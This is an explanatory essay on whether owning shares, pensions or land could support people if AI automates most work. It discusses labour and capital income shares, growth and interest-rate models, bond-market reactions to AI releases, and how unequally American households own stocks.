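# Whether Owning Shares and Land Would Keep Humans Tied to an AI-Driven Economy

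## The claim that ownership can replace wages

Most adults live mainly on what they earn by working. If artificial intelligence (AI) and robots took over most of that work, people would need another source of income, and a common proposal is that they could get it from property. Someone who owns part of a growing economy, through shares, a pension fund, a house or a plot of land, receives income whether or not any employer wants to hire them. Some economists and founders of AI companies defend the proposal. Its critics mostly accept that machines would make the economy richer, but doubt that today's owners would receive the new wealth or be able to keep it.

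### Shares, rent and the division of income

A share is a slice of ownership in a company. Its owner can make money from dividends, which are the part of the profit that the company pays out in cash, or by selling the share after its price rises. An index fund holds shares in every company on a list, so its owner earns the average result without having to guess which companies will do well. A tenant who rents property pays for both the building, which someone could put up elsewhere, and the site, which nobody can reproduce. Economists call the income from the site alone land rent. The return on any of these assets is what it yields in a year, after inflation, as a percentage of its value.

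A country's income is divided between the labour share, which people receive for their work, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of assets and includes profits and land rent. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the labour share at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It had stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to *Fed's Barr* (2026), a Reuters report on a speech by the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr. The Commerce Department also measures pay and benefits as a share of all the income earned in producing the country's output. That share fell to 49.6% in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

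These figures are weak evidence about AI. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, said the productivity gains behind the shift largely came before the AI boom, from ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. He also saw no reason for the labour share to stop falling at 50%.

### What the founders of Mechanize argue

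A popular comparison predicts that human workers will become obsolete, as farm horses did once tractors could do their work. The economist Brian Albrecht disputes this on economic grounds in *You are not a horse* (2026). The ownership claim is a different reply, which is that people, unlike horses, can own shares in the companies whose machines replace them.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the claim most confidently in *Life after work*. They founded and run Mechanize, a company that aims to bring about full automation as soon as possible, so they have a stake in the answer. Full automation here means that machines can do every economically useful task at lower cost than people. The three founders expect wages to collapse when that happens, potentially below what a person needs to stay alive. But they argue that wages are only one kind of income, and are a good guide to living standards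 only while most people depend on them.

The argument is that machines that displace workers still produce what those workers produced, and firms can multiply the machine workforce far faster than the human population grows. The extra production has to become somebody's income. Most families already own something, usually a retirement portfolio or a home, which now supplies only a small part of what they live on. In a vastly richer world, the founders argue, even a small holding would probably pay for a comfortable retirement.

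They give Qatar as an example of such a society. Migrants make up about 94% of its workforce, while citizens can draw minimum pensions worth more than $5,700 a month and retire as early as 50. For the United States, they assume a tenfold rise in output, which they consider very conservative. If tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could close the funding gap in Social Security, the public pension system, lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year.

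Both illustrations describe government payments rather than income from private property. A Qatari pensioner collects money as a citizen, and the $150,000 is a public pension that depends on taxation. The case for private holdings rests on the shorter argument that most families own some assets and that small holdings would be enough. The founders acknowledge that people who own next to nothing when automation arrives could lead dreary lives "and perhaps even starve", but they judge this risk small for citizens of rich democracies. Public social spending in developed countries has risen over a century from single digits to between 15% and 35% of national output, and they expect it to keep rising. *Life after work* therefore promises that property will support people who own enough of it and that redistribution will support everyone else.

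### When machines stop needing workers

Ownership can replace wages only if income shifts from workers to owners, and accumulating capital has not reliably caused that shift in the past. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel use hammers to explain why. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as hammers multiply, each one earns less and the hands that use them earn more. They make the same point about a desert whose few oases belong to a small group. One owner who digs another oasis gains, but if all of them dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by a larger factor than the quantity rises, and the owners as a group end up poorer.

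Economists say that capital and labour are gross complements when piling up capital lowers the capital share in this way, and gross substitutes when it raises the share. A standard formula captures both cases:

Y = A[aK^p + (1 − a)L^p]^(1/p)

Y is total output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the general level of technology. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on capital. The number p determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − p), which measures how easily firms can swap capital for labour. An elasticity of 2 means that when wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment, firms use about 20% more equipment relative to labour.

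If competitive markets pay each unit of capital and labour what it adds to output, the ratio of the capital share to the labour share is [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^p. Suppose the capital share starts at 40%, so the ratio is two thirds, and capital then grows a hundredfold while labour stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 2, p is 0.5, the ratio rises by a factor of 10 (the square root of 100), and the capital share rises to about 87%. If the elasticity is 0.5, p is −1, the ratio falls by a factor of 100, and the capital share drops to about 0.7%.

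| After capital grows a hundredfold | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share (40% at the start) | 87% | 0.7% |
| Total output | 21 times as high | 1.7 times as high |
| Wages | 4.6 times as high | 2.7 times as high |
| Owners' total income | 46 times as high | 97% lower |

At an elasticity of exactly 1, the capital share would stay at 40%. Most evidence suggests that the elasticity has been below 1 in the past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not substitute easily for labour, at least in the United States. The capital share in developed countries has historically moved between 20% and 40%, without the steady climb that easy substitution would produce. Trammell and Patel partly disagree with the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that the wealth of the rich tends to outgrow everyone else's.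 They think he was wrong about the past because capital could not easily replace labour, but will probably be right about the future because robots that can use tools would remove the shortage of workers.

If that is correct, it strengthens the ownership claim. A tenfold rise in output, combined with a rise in capital's share of income from 40% to nearly 100%, would multiply owners' total income by about 25. Not every existing holding would grow that much, because much of the income would come from machines that still have to be built and paid for.

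### What happens to wages

Wages rise in both columns of the table, so pay can rise even as the labour share falls. The Mechanize founders need a further argument for the collapse in wages they predict.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy where AI capital competes with workers for tasks. In this model, more AI lowers the labour share once the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and workers exceeds 1, but it lowers wages only once that elasticity exceeds roughly 3.

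In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that computing power can in principle do all economically valuable work, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the supply of computing power grows without bound. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Growth stalls without bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food. People value supplementary work, such as arts and crafts or hospitality, but the economy can keep growing without it. In his model, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. They may leave some supplementary work to people, because the computing power would be worth more elsewhere.

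In the simplest version, where every task is a bottleneck, output becomes a sum:

Y = A(Q + H)

Before AGI, labour and machines make each other more productive. After AGI, their contributions only add up, and a worker is worth the computing power it would take to reproduce their work. Wages converge to that value and stay there while the economy's total computing power keeps growing. People in supplementary jobs earn even less, because at any higher wage automating their jobs would be cheaper.

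On Restrepo's assumptions, labour's share of income cannot exceed H/(Q + H), where H is the computing power of all human brains and Q is that of machines. This limit tends to zero as Q grows. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and the world's computers, on 2023 data, at about 10^21. Eight billion brains would therefore have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing power of the world's computers. Once computers matched the brains, labour's share could be at most half, and after a further hundredfold growth in computing power, about 1%. Restrepo cites estimates for the very long run as high as 10^54, so on his assumptions the labour share would eventually approach zero, and only the timing is uncertain.

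In Restrepo's model, workers as a group still earn at least as much as they did before AGI. To prove this, he imagines moving a small part of the workforce into a zone without AGI, where they produce what they used to produce. If markets already use everyone efficiently, the move cannot raise total output, so these workers must earn at least as much outside the zone as the old wage they would earn inside it. The result applies to workers' total earnings, not to each person's. If computing power is plentiful and automation is limited only by a lack of suitable algorithms, firms automate each task as soon as an algorithm for it exists, and the pay for a particular skill can drop suddenly.

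The proof also assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. A zone without AGI would still need land and energy, and machines would compete for both. Barnett (2025) worries about this case in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written nine months before *Life after work*. When AI workers multiply but some essential input cannot, each extra worker, human or AI, adds less output. Wages fall towards the cost of running the cheapest worker, and an AI may need far less than a human body does. Comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain when each specialises in what it gives up least to produce, does not rule this out, because it guarantees gains from trade but not a wage that buys enough food. Barnett guessed that there was a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within a hundred.

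Restrepo answers in a footnote that even then the sum of wages and land income would rise. That is true of the total, and it is a small version of the ownership argument. A worker who also owned land would be better off, while a tenant with the same job might not.

### Why labour might keep a share

Ownership may have less to replace, because wages could hold up in jobs that are only partly automated. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, stresses the "weak links" in production, which needs many tasks to go right, and says that whichever input is still scarce earns the high returns. Computers spread everywhere, but their prices fell so quickly that the share of US income going to information technology stayed under 5%. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are more of them today, on higher pay, because reading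 scans is only one of the things they do. Jones expects wages to rise in some cases when three quarters of a job's tasks are automated, and to fall when all of them are, as with Uber drivers.

New kinds of work could help too. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles at about 40% if automation creates no new tasks for people, and at about 60% if new tasks fully keep pace. Both this mechanism and Jones's depend on people still doing some things more cheaply than machines, which full automation rules out by definition. They are therefore more relevant to the transition to full automation than to the economy that follows.

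Demand for human company and handiwork could outlast even full automation. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, argues that as people get richer they shift their spending towards goods whose value depends on who made or provided them, such as teaching, therapy, hospitality and craft. Starbucks tried running its shops with fewer staff and more machinery, decided this had been a mistake, and is hiring more baristas per shop. In an experiment with art prints, being the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44% and of AI-generated work by 21%. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* notes that live music is still everywhere after 130 years of recordings. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may well shrink, but not to zero.

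Trammell built perhaps the sharpest version of this argument, before rejecting it, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). In his example, a consumer's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is now machine-made goods and L is human services. Machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as people can, and nobody needs human services to live well. But satisfaction from machine-made goods levels off. With L fixed at 1, their share of spending falls from about 91% when K is 1 to 48% when K is 5 and 1% when K is 10, so nearly all income ends up going to human services.

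Trammell doubts that real life will follow the formula, because inventors create new goods rather than just more of the same one. Americans drink many times more soda per head than a century ago, and the formula would predict that the original Coca-Cola, whose maker limits its supply, takes a growing share of their spending. Instead, its share of soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%, as rivals introduced new drinks. Human services also take time, so people who spend an evening at a concert give up the impressive entertainment that machines could offer. And although richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, the US labour share has fallen in recent decades as the country has grown richer.

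In a comment to Imas, Trammell objected that the spending of today's rich is a poor guide to spending in a far richer society, just as a wealthy medieval household's spending would be a poor guide to a modern American's. His argument seems stronger for the very long run, but it rests on an analogy whose examples are products, and a person's attention may be harder to replace than a soft drink. Even if he is wrong and labour's total share of income stays healthy, most of it could go to a few star entertainers, and most people would still need another income.

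### A rising capital share need not reach 100%

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Albrecht (2026) uses investment incentives to challenge the claim that capital's share of income will reach 100%. Albrecht finds it plausible that AI makes it easy to substitute machines for people and pushes the capital share up, perhaps to 70%. Reaching 100% would require either that machines be perfect substitutes for people in every task or that capital keep growing without limit, and people add capital only while it is profitable.

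The hurdle is the return savers want for waiting, say 3% a year, plus the value their machines lose. Rapid progress makes that loss large, because next year's chips make this year's worth less. Albrecht considers a loss of 30% a year plausible for advanced AI hardware. Capital would then have to yield more than 33% a year before depreciation, no matter how much capital already existed. In the worked example above, with an elasticity of 2, the yield per unit of capital never falls below 40% of its starting level. It would have to start above 80% a year to stay above the hurdle forever, unless technology kept making capital more productive. Trammell and Patel expect technology to do so, and Albrecht grants that cheaper machines would also lower the hurdle. Nobody has measured whether these effects would outweigh the faster depreciation.

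The objection also applies to Restrepo's model. In it, machines are in effect perfect substitutes for workers, yet wages do not fall to zero. Labour's share of income vanishes only because he assumes that computing power grows without bound, an assumption Albrecht questions.

For the ownership claim, though, much of this dispute is about timing and degree. If output rose tenfold while the labour share halved from 60% to 30%, total wages would be five times as high, and few people would need dividends to get by. Owners would also do well. Albrecht raises a more serious problem for redistribution, which the Mechanize founders rely on to support people without assets. If savers require a fixed after-tax return, a tax on capital leads them to save less, so capital becomes scarcer and wages fall. While labour still earns a good part of total income, workers could end up bearing a tax that was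 meant to help them. Taxes on consumption or land would avoid some of this problem.

### Three separate questions

These models divide income between labour and capital, but they don't specify which people, if any, own the capital. People who cite them often go from "capital gets nearly everything" to "people with capital will be fine" and then to "people will still be in charge", although these are claims about different things.

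Whether owners can live on their income depends on what their assets earn, on prices, and on how much they own to begin with. Shareholdings are far more unequal than pay. *Life after work* argues for a hopeful answer to the question of whether owners can live on this income.

A household could easily pass that test while humans' overall share of the economy shrank. Suppose its dividends grow from $2,000 to $20,000 a year while the economy grows a thousandfold. Its share of total income would fall to a hundredth of what it was. Whether humans keep their share of all wealth is therefore a separate question, particularly if AI systems can come to own assets.

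Income does not automatically give people influence over what firms build, whom they serve or which laws govern them. People might stay rich while losing that influence (relative disempowerment), or lose even the means to meet basic needs in a rich economy (absolute disempowerment). The comparison with Qatar obscures this because Qatar's citizens live well without doing most of the work, but their state also writes the law, commands the police and decides which migrants may stay. The formula for output does not imply that humans would have similar power over their machines.

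## What a shareholding would earn in a fast-growing economy

Shareholders gain from economic growth only if their company turns part of the extra output into profit, then either pays that profit out as dividends or reinvests it in a way that makes the shares worth more. The gains can go to somebody else before either happens.

### From output to dividends

Suppose a payroll company spends $10 million a year on staff, and an AI system could do the same work with $2 million of computing. Switching would save the company $8 million a year. Its shareholders would keep that saving if no competitor could use the system, but if rivals could rent it too, they would undercut one another until most of the saving went to customers through lower prices.

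A developer of the AI system with no serious competitors could charge almost $10 million, since the payroll company's alternative is to keep paying its staff. Several developers with equally good systems would bid the price down towards the $2 million that the computing costs. But they all need chips and electricity, and if those are scarce, the suppliers can raise their prices and take much of the margin. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) sorts investments similarly: companies that AGI can replace lose value, while AGI itself and whatever it needs gain value.

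The owner of an index fund gains whether the developer, the chip maker or the power company wins, provided the winner is in the index, which it may not be at first. Trammell and Patel point out that a significant part of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand very quickly, largely by taking market share from established ones. These firms are typically still private, so the public cannot buy their shares on a stock exchange. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Some listed companies own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI, so fund owners get part of the gain, but they also bear the losses of the established firms they already hold.

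Even a successful AI company might not enrich its shareholders. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) note that a company may have promised to cap its profits, as OpenAI had at the time, or to donate everything above some threshold. A government might also nationalise the company to spread the benefits.

Competition threatens the ownership claim less than the payroll example suggests, because it removes only profit above the ordinary return on capital. Investors won't pay for data centres or robot factories unless they expect to earn at least what they could earn elsewhere. If machines produce nearly everything and additional machines stay useful, that ordinary return could be very high, and people could earn it without having picked the winning companies. Competition would mainly hurt investors who had paid high prices for AI shares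 in the hope of a lasting monopoly.

Suppose a company earns 30% a year on its capital. It can pay all of this out and stop growing, or reinvest all of it, so that shareholders who need cash have to sell some of their shares. If the shares trade at the value of the company's capital, an owner can spend 30% of the holding's value each year in both cases without reducing that value. The relevant return is what remains after replacing old machines, which is only 3% in Albrecht's example of AI hardware.

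### How large a holding would be enough

The holding a person needs to live on returns alone is

W = c/r

where W is the value of the holding, c is yearly spending and r is the return. Someone who spends $40,000 a year needs $800,000 at a return of 5%, but only about $133,000 at 30% and $40,000 at 100%. This is why the founders of Mechanize can expect small holdings to support a comfortable retirement. Trammell and Patel think returns under full automation would probably be many times higher than 5%. At Albrecht's 3%, the same spending would take $1.3 million.

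A small holding with a high return is also vulnerable to a single bad year. The last column of the table assumes that the holding earns nothing for one year while the owner still spends $40,000, and that it earns its normal return every year after that.

| Return | Holding that yields $40,000 a year | How long it lasts after one year without a return |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $800,000 | About 61 years |
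| 30% | $133,000 | Less than 5 years |
| 100% | $40,000 | Already gone |

The owner of $133,000 has $93,000 left after the bad year. At 30% that earns $28,000, so the owner has to draw down the holding further every year. Today, people who run down their savings can often go back to work, but Trammell and Patel argue that in an automated economy neither people who spend their capital nor their heirs could ever recover. A cautious owner would therefore want considerably more than W.

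A holding of zero earns zero at any return. Falling prices would help people who own something. If competition among AI firms halved the cost of living, c would drop to $20,000 and every holding in the table could be half as large. But a person with neither wages nor property could not pay even the lower prices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *Dos Capital*, where he wrote that prices fall and quality rises, "and then anyone without enough capital starves anyway". He was replying to the investor Garry Tan, who had argued that open markets are far better than redistribution.

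So far the owner's spending has stayed the same from year to year. If it has to rise at a rate g, the formula becomes

W = c/(r − g)

The return is already adjusted for general inflation, so g covers costs that rise faster than other prices, such as rent in a crowded city. It also covers the extra spending needed to keep up with everyone else's living standards as society gets richer. At a return of 31%, an owner needs $129,000 to spend a constant $40,000 a year. If spending starts at $40,000 and rises 10% a year, the owner needs $190,000, and if it rises 30% a year, the owner needs $4 million.

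The 31% comes from Chow and colleagues. In their simplest calculation, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is 1% plus the growth rate of the economy, so 30% growth gives a rate of 31%. With 1% growth, the rate would be 2%, and an owner would again need $4 million to keep pace with the economy. Under this rule, faster growth greatly reduces the wealth needed to secure a fixed standard of living, but not the wealth needed to keep up with everyone else.

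### Why share prices can fall while dividends rise

Interest rates rise with expected growth because people like to spread their spending over their lives. Those who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge higher rates. Chow and colleagues show that fear of extinction would have the same effect, since people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money. They argue that long-term real interest rates would rise sharply if investors expected transformative AI, whether they thought it would bring rapid growth or extinction.

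Higher interest rates reduce what buyers will pay today for a dividend that arrives in the future. If dividends grow at a steady rate g forever and investors require a return r, a share is worth

P = D/(r − g)

where D is next year's dividend. Faster growth raises g, which pushes the price up, but it also raises r, which pushes the price down. The price falls if the required return goes up by more than one percentage point for each extra point of growth, and rises if it goes up by less.

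Suppose a share will pay $5 next year, investors require a 7% return, and they expect dividends to grow by 2% a year. The share is worth $100. Then, after news about AI, everyone expects dividends to grow by 10% a year instead.

| Rise in required return per extra point of growth | New required return | Share price now | Dividend ten years after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 points | 11.2% | $403 | $13 |
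| 1 point | 15% | $100 | $13 |
| 1.5 points | 19% | $56 | $13 |

Without the news, the later dividend would have been about $6, so the owner's income more than doubles whatever happens to the share price. Trammell and Patel use this reasoning to argue that an index fund's dividends would rise and that a fall in share prices would not be the relevant comparison.

The argument holds for people who can live on dividends. If the share price fell from $100 to $56, a retiree who planned to sell this year would lose nearly half the value of their shares, and the price would take a little over six years to return to $100. Someone who hasn't bought yet would benefit, because they could pay $56 for what used to cost $100.

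Chow and colleagues studied how strongly real interest rates respond to expected growth. They used inflation-linked bonds, whose yields show real rates directly because the payments rise with consumer prices. Many countries do not issue these bonds, so the researchers also took the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds and subtracted the inflation that professional forecasters expected, using surveys that covered 89 countries. A rise of one percentage point in the growth forecasters expected over the next decade went with a rise of between 0.2 and 1 point in real rates, with an average of 0.53.

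Taken literally, the average means that AI-driven growth would raise share prices. Other evidence suggests the opposite. Chow and colleagues cite a study of mortgage borrowers whose result implies that interest rates rise by ten points for each point of growth, which would make share prices fall steeply. In an online summary of their work, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also mention that the economist John Cochrane considers falling prices the realistic case. (Both texts reverse the condition under which prices fall, but the mortgage example agrees with the formula above.)

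The data cannot settle how real rates would respond to such fast growth, because nobody has observed anything like it. To limit noise, Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point from one survey to the next. Changes in expected growth also explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in real rate changes. Such a weak relationship, measured over small changes, is a poor guide to what would happen if growth rose from 2% to 30%.

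### What bond markets have done so far

Real interest rates in the United States have risen during the AI boom. Many estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested whether AI was the reason. They added up the changes in four market-based estimates during the three-day windows around major AI model releases. If AI news had driven the increase, much of it should have occurred in these windows, but the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and most of the rise remains unexplained.

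Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found a similar pattern around 30 AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The drop was concentrated around 17 releases after which the expected date for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved earlier. Yields changed little around the other 13. The S&P 500 index of large US companies and shares in the chip maker Nvidia mostly moved as they would have on randomly chosen dates.

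This fall in interest rates is hard to reconcile with the theory that AI-driven growth raises them. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi consider, it means that after an average release, investors either cut their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or thought an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, was slightly less likely, and either would be an odd reaction to faster progress.

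Investors might instead expect the growth to go to other people. Caleb Maresca of New York University models this case in a paper whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the return on safe assets falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return that shareholders earn over safe assets, widens from 6% to more than 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that good news about AI in such an economy shifts wealth towards people who hold risky assets. The households that set the price of safe bonds expect to have less to spend, so they save more and accept a lower yield.

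If Maresca is right, the return r in W = c/r would differ widely between kinds of savings. Someone who wanted to spend $40,000 a year would need $200,000 in shares that earned 20%, or $8 million in government bonds that paid 0.5%. A saver with a decent pension in bonds could miss out on almost as much of the growth as someone with no savings.

Andrews and Farboodi also cite Björkegren's finding that yields fall when companies release closed models, which only the developer can run, and rise after the release of open ones, which anyone can download. That would fit with investors expecting a few owners to capture the gains from closed models and many users to share the gains from open ones. Andrews and Farboodi mention another possible explanation, that AI-driven growth would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Their data cannot separate the possible explanations.

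Economic models in which owners gain still differ on whether interest rates rise or fall. In Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households expect that the wealthier they are when AI arrives, the more of its labour they will control, so they race to accumulate capital beforehand. This raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the race. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that AI shifts income towards capital owners, who save much of it, and that their saving lowers interest rates over time. In his model, optimistic share prices can also lead to a lasting expansion of the economy even if they later fall, but investors who bought at the peak would still lose money.

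The event studies only measure how bonds react to news over days or weeks, so they are weak evidence of what shares would earn under full automation. But they undermine the assumption that ordinary savings will automatically earn more as AI improves.

### AI shares as insurance

Someone who fears losing a salary to AI could buy shares in the companies that would profit from it. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) estimates the cost of this protection. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write nearly all of the paper and acknowledges that one of its propositions, about whether households would block AI development, is wrong as written. The estimates of share prices do not depend on that proposition.

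In the model, each year brings a small chance that a sudden improvement in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, leaving the household with 25% less than before. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32% after the jump. Their dividends become 3.2 times as large, while those of other companies grow by 20%. Investors value AI shares because they pay most when household incomes drop. If the chance of a jump is 1% a year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs.

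An investor with $532,000 could therefore buy ordinary shares that pay $40,000 a year, or AI shares that pay about $20,000. After a jump, the ordinary shares would pay $48,000 and the AI shares $64,000. Buying AI shares as insurance against a jump means giving up about half of the dividend income every year until it happens, and it may never happen. If the yearly chance of a jump were 0.1%, the two kinds of shares would cost nearly the same, so the cost of the insurance depends heavily on that chance, which nobody knows.

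The protection is also incomplete because much of the gain would go to founders, early investors and the owners of companies that don't exist yet, whose stakes households cannot buy. Chen finds that most of the difference in price would disappear if households could buy these stakes. The risk of extinction also makes AI shares less attractive, since no one would be alive to receive the dividends.

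Market prices are consistent with some demand for this kind of insurance. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. But part of that difference comes from growth in technology companies' earnings, and optimism about AI would produce the same pattern. Workers with no savings cannot buy this insurance.

### Living on other people's wealth

People without shares or wages would need a transfer from somebody who has them, and voluntary gifts could take a long time to become large enough. Suppose American billionaires own $6 trillion and are willing to give away 1% of their wealth. Giving each of the world's eight billion people the equivalent of $500,000 would cost $4,000 trillion. For 1% of the billionaires' wealth to cover that, their fortunes would have to double about 16 times, to around 70,000 times their present size, measured by what the money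 can buy for human needs.

This would take nearly 230 years if the fortunes grew by 5% a year, 42 years at 30%, and 16 years at 100%. Smaller gifts would not shorten the wait by much. At a return of 30%, a gift of $133,000 would let each person spend $40,000 a year, but the fortunes would still have to double about 14 times, which would take 37 years. A person who already owned $133,000 in shares could live on them from the first year they earned 30%.

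Taxes could raise far more than a 1% gift. In Chen's most extreme example, output grows tenfold but the typical household's share falls to a twentieth of what it was, so the household's consumption halves. A 30% tax on the AI owners would raise that consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even if more than a quarter of the revenue were wasted. Mowshowitz agrees that a very small tax could keep everyone comfortable if the economy became that rich and people could still enforce the tax. But he considers even government payments a form of charity once the recipients have no leverage over those who pay. Shareholders do not rely on generosity for their dividends, as long as courts continue to enforce their claims.

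## Who holds shares and who can buy into AI firms

If nobody bought, sold or gave away shares between now and full automation, today's holders would receive all the income from them. In the United States, most of that income would go to the richest tenth of households. Most people in the world would receive little or nothing.

### How unequally Americans own shares

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, because they own nothing or owe at least as much as they own. Ownership of shares in listed companies is even more unequal, as these figures for 2023 show.

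| Households, ranked by wealth | Part of all household-owned public shares | Average holding, as a multiple of the national average |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 0.02 |

Even if everyone within each group owned the same amount, the Gini coefficient for shares would be 0.90. Evening out holdings within a group can never raise a Gini coefficient, so the true figure must be at least that high, though Trammell and Patel hesitate to call 0.90 a minimum.

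If these proportions stay fixed, the average household in the poorest half would receive $40,000 a year from its shares only if the average American household received $2 million and the average household in the richest 1% received $108 million. US output is now roughly $230,000 per household. After the tenfold rise that the Mechanize founders assume, nearly all output would have to go to holders of listed shares for the poorest half to live on theirs. Small holdings could be enough for many families in the middle, but the poorest half would also need redistribution or far more growth.

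Newer figures are similar. Liverance (2026) reports in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* that the richest tenth own 88% of the stocks that households hold outside retirement accounts. The table puts this share at 93%, but the two figures may not cover exactly the same holdings, so the difference is weak evidence that ownership is spreading. Duprey (2026) reports in *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* that the richest 1% own 88 times as much stock as the whole bottom half. The bottom half contains fifty times as many households, so the average household in the top 1% owns about 4,400 times as much stock as the average household in the bottom half.

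Trammell and Patel also argue that if nearly all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75, today's figure for wealth. They expect it to go higher, because the poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, while most of the gains would go to firms. They use 0.95 as an illustration. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

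### What retirement accounts add

Many American families own shares only through an employer retirement account such as a 401(k), which usually invests in funds. The Federal Reserve surveys families about these accounts every three years. Beren (2026), in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, reports that 56% of families held stock in some form in the 2025 survey, down from 58% in 2022. The other 44% held none, up from the 42% that Trammell and Patel cite for 2022. Only 19% of families owned individual shares directly.

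Other surveys found similar results. In April 2026 the pollster Gallup found that 58% of adults owned stock, according to a Motley Fool article republished by KBEW 98 Country. The same article cites a Federal Reserve finding that 61% of adults have a retirement account and 37% hold investments outside one. The share of middle-income households that own mutual funds, which pool many people's savings, rose from 43% in 2005 to 57% in 2025, according to the fund industry's trade body, ICI (2025).

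A family can own shares without owning enough to live on the returns. Among families who own shares directly, the median holding is $30,000. The average is much higher, at $524,300, because a few very large portfolios pull it up. A $30,000 holding would pay $1,500 a year at a 5% return, $9,000 at 30%, and $40,000 only at 133%. The median and average exclude retirement accounts, where these families may have more.

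U.S. household wealth is very unequal even when pensions are included. The top 1% hold 32.5% of it, the largest share since Federal Reserve records began in 1989, and the bottom half hold 2.3% (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). Within the top 1%, the wealth of the richest 0.1% has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest has grown 68% (Osmonbekov, 2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*).

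How much people gain from shares held for their retirement also depends on the type of pension. The owner of a 401(k) gains when the shares in it pay more. A traditional pension promises a fixed sum based on salary and years of service, so its members have no automatic claim to more money if any shares the pension fund owns do well. Their employer, or the taxpayers behind a public scheme, would keep most of the surplus.

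Recent growth in wealth has also missed many people who had little to start with. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) describes moderate gains in income and net worth for most families, but signs of financial stress in a growing minority. Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026) reports that the median net worth of the poorest quarter fell 56% in the same survey. These families own so little that the fall may be a small sum, but it leaves them even further from living off income from property.

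American families headed by someone aged 75 or older are now the wealthiest, while the youngest families lost wealth between 2022 and 2025, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). Young people normally catch up by saving part of their wages. Trammell and Patel point out that full automation would end this, so people who were still young at that point would depend on gifts, inheritances or the state. They expect parents either to pass on wealth much earlier in life or to leave their children far poorer than themselves for decades.

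Stocks made up a record 33% of US household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). This ties shareholders more closely to growth in company profits and exposes them to larger losses if investors have been too optimistic about AI.

### Countries that own little capital

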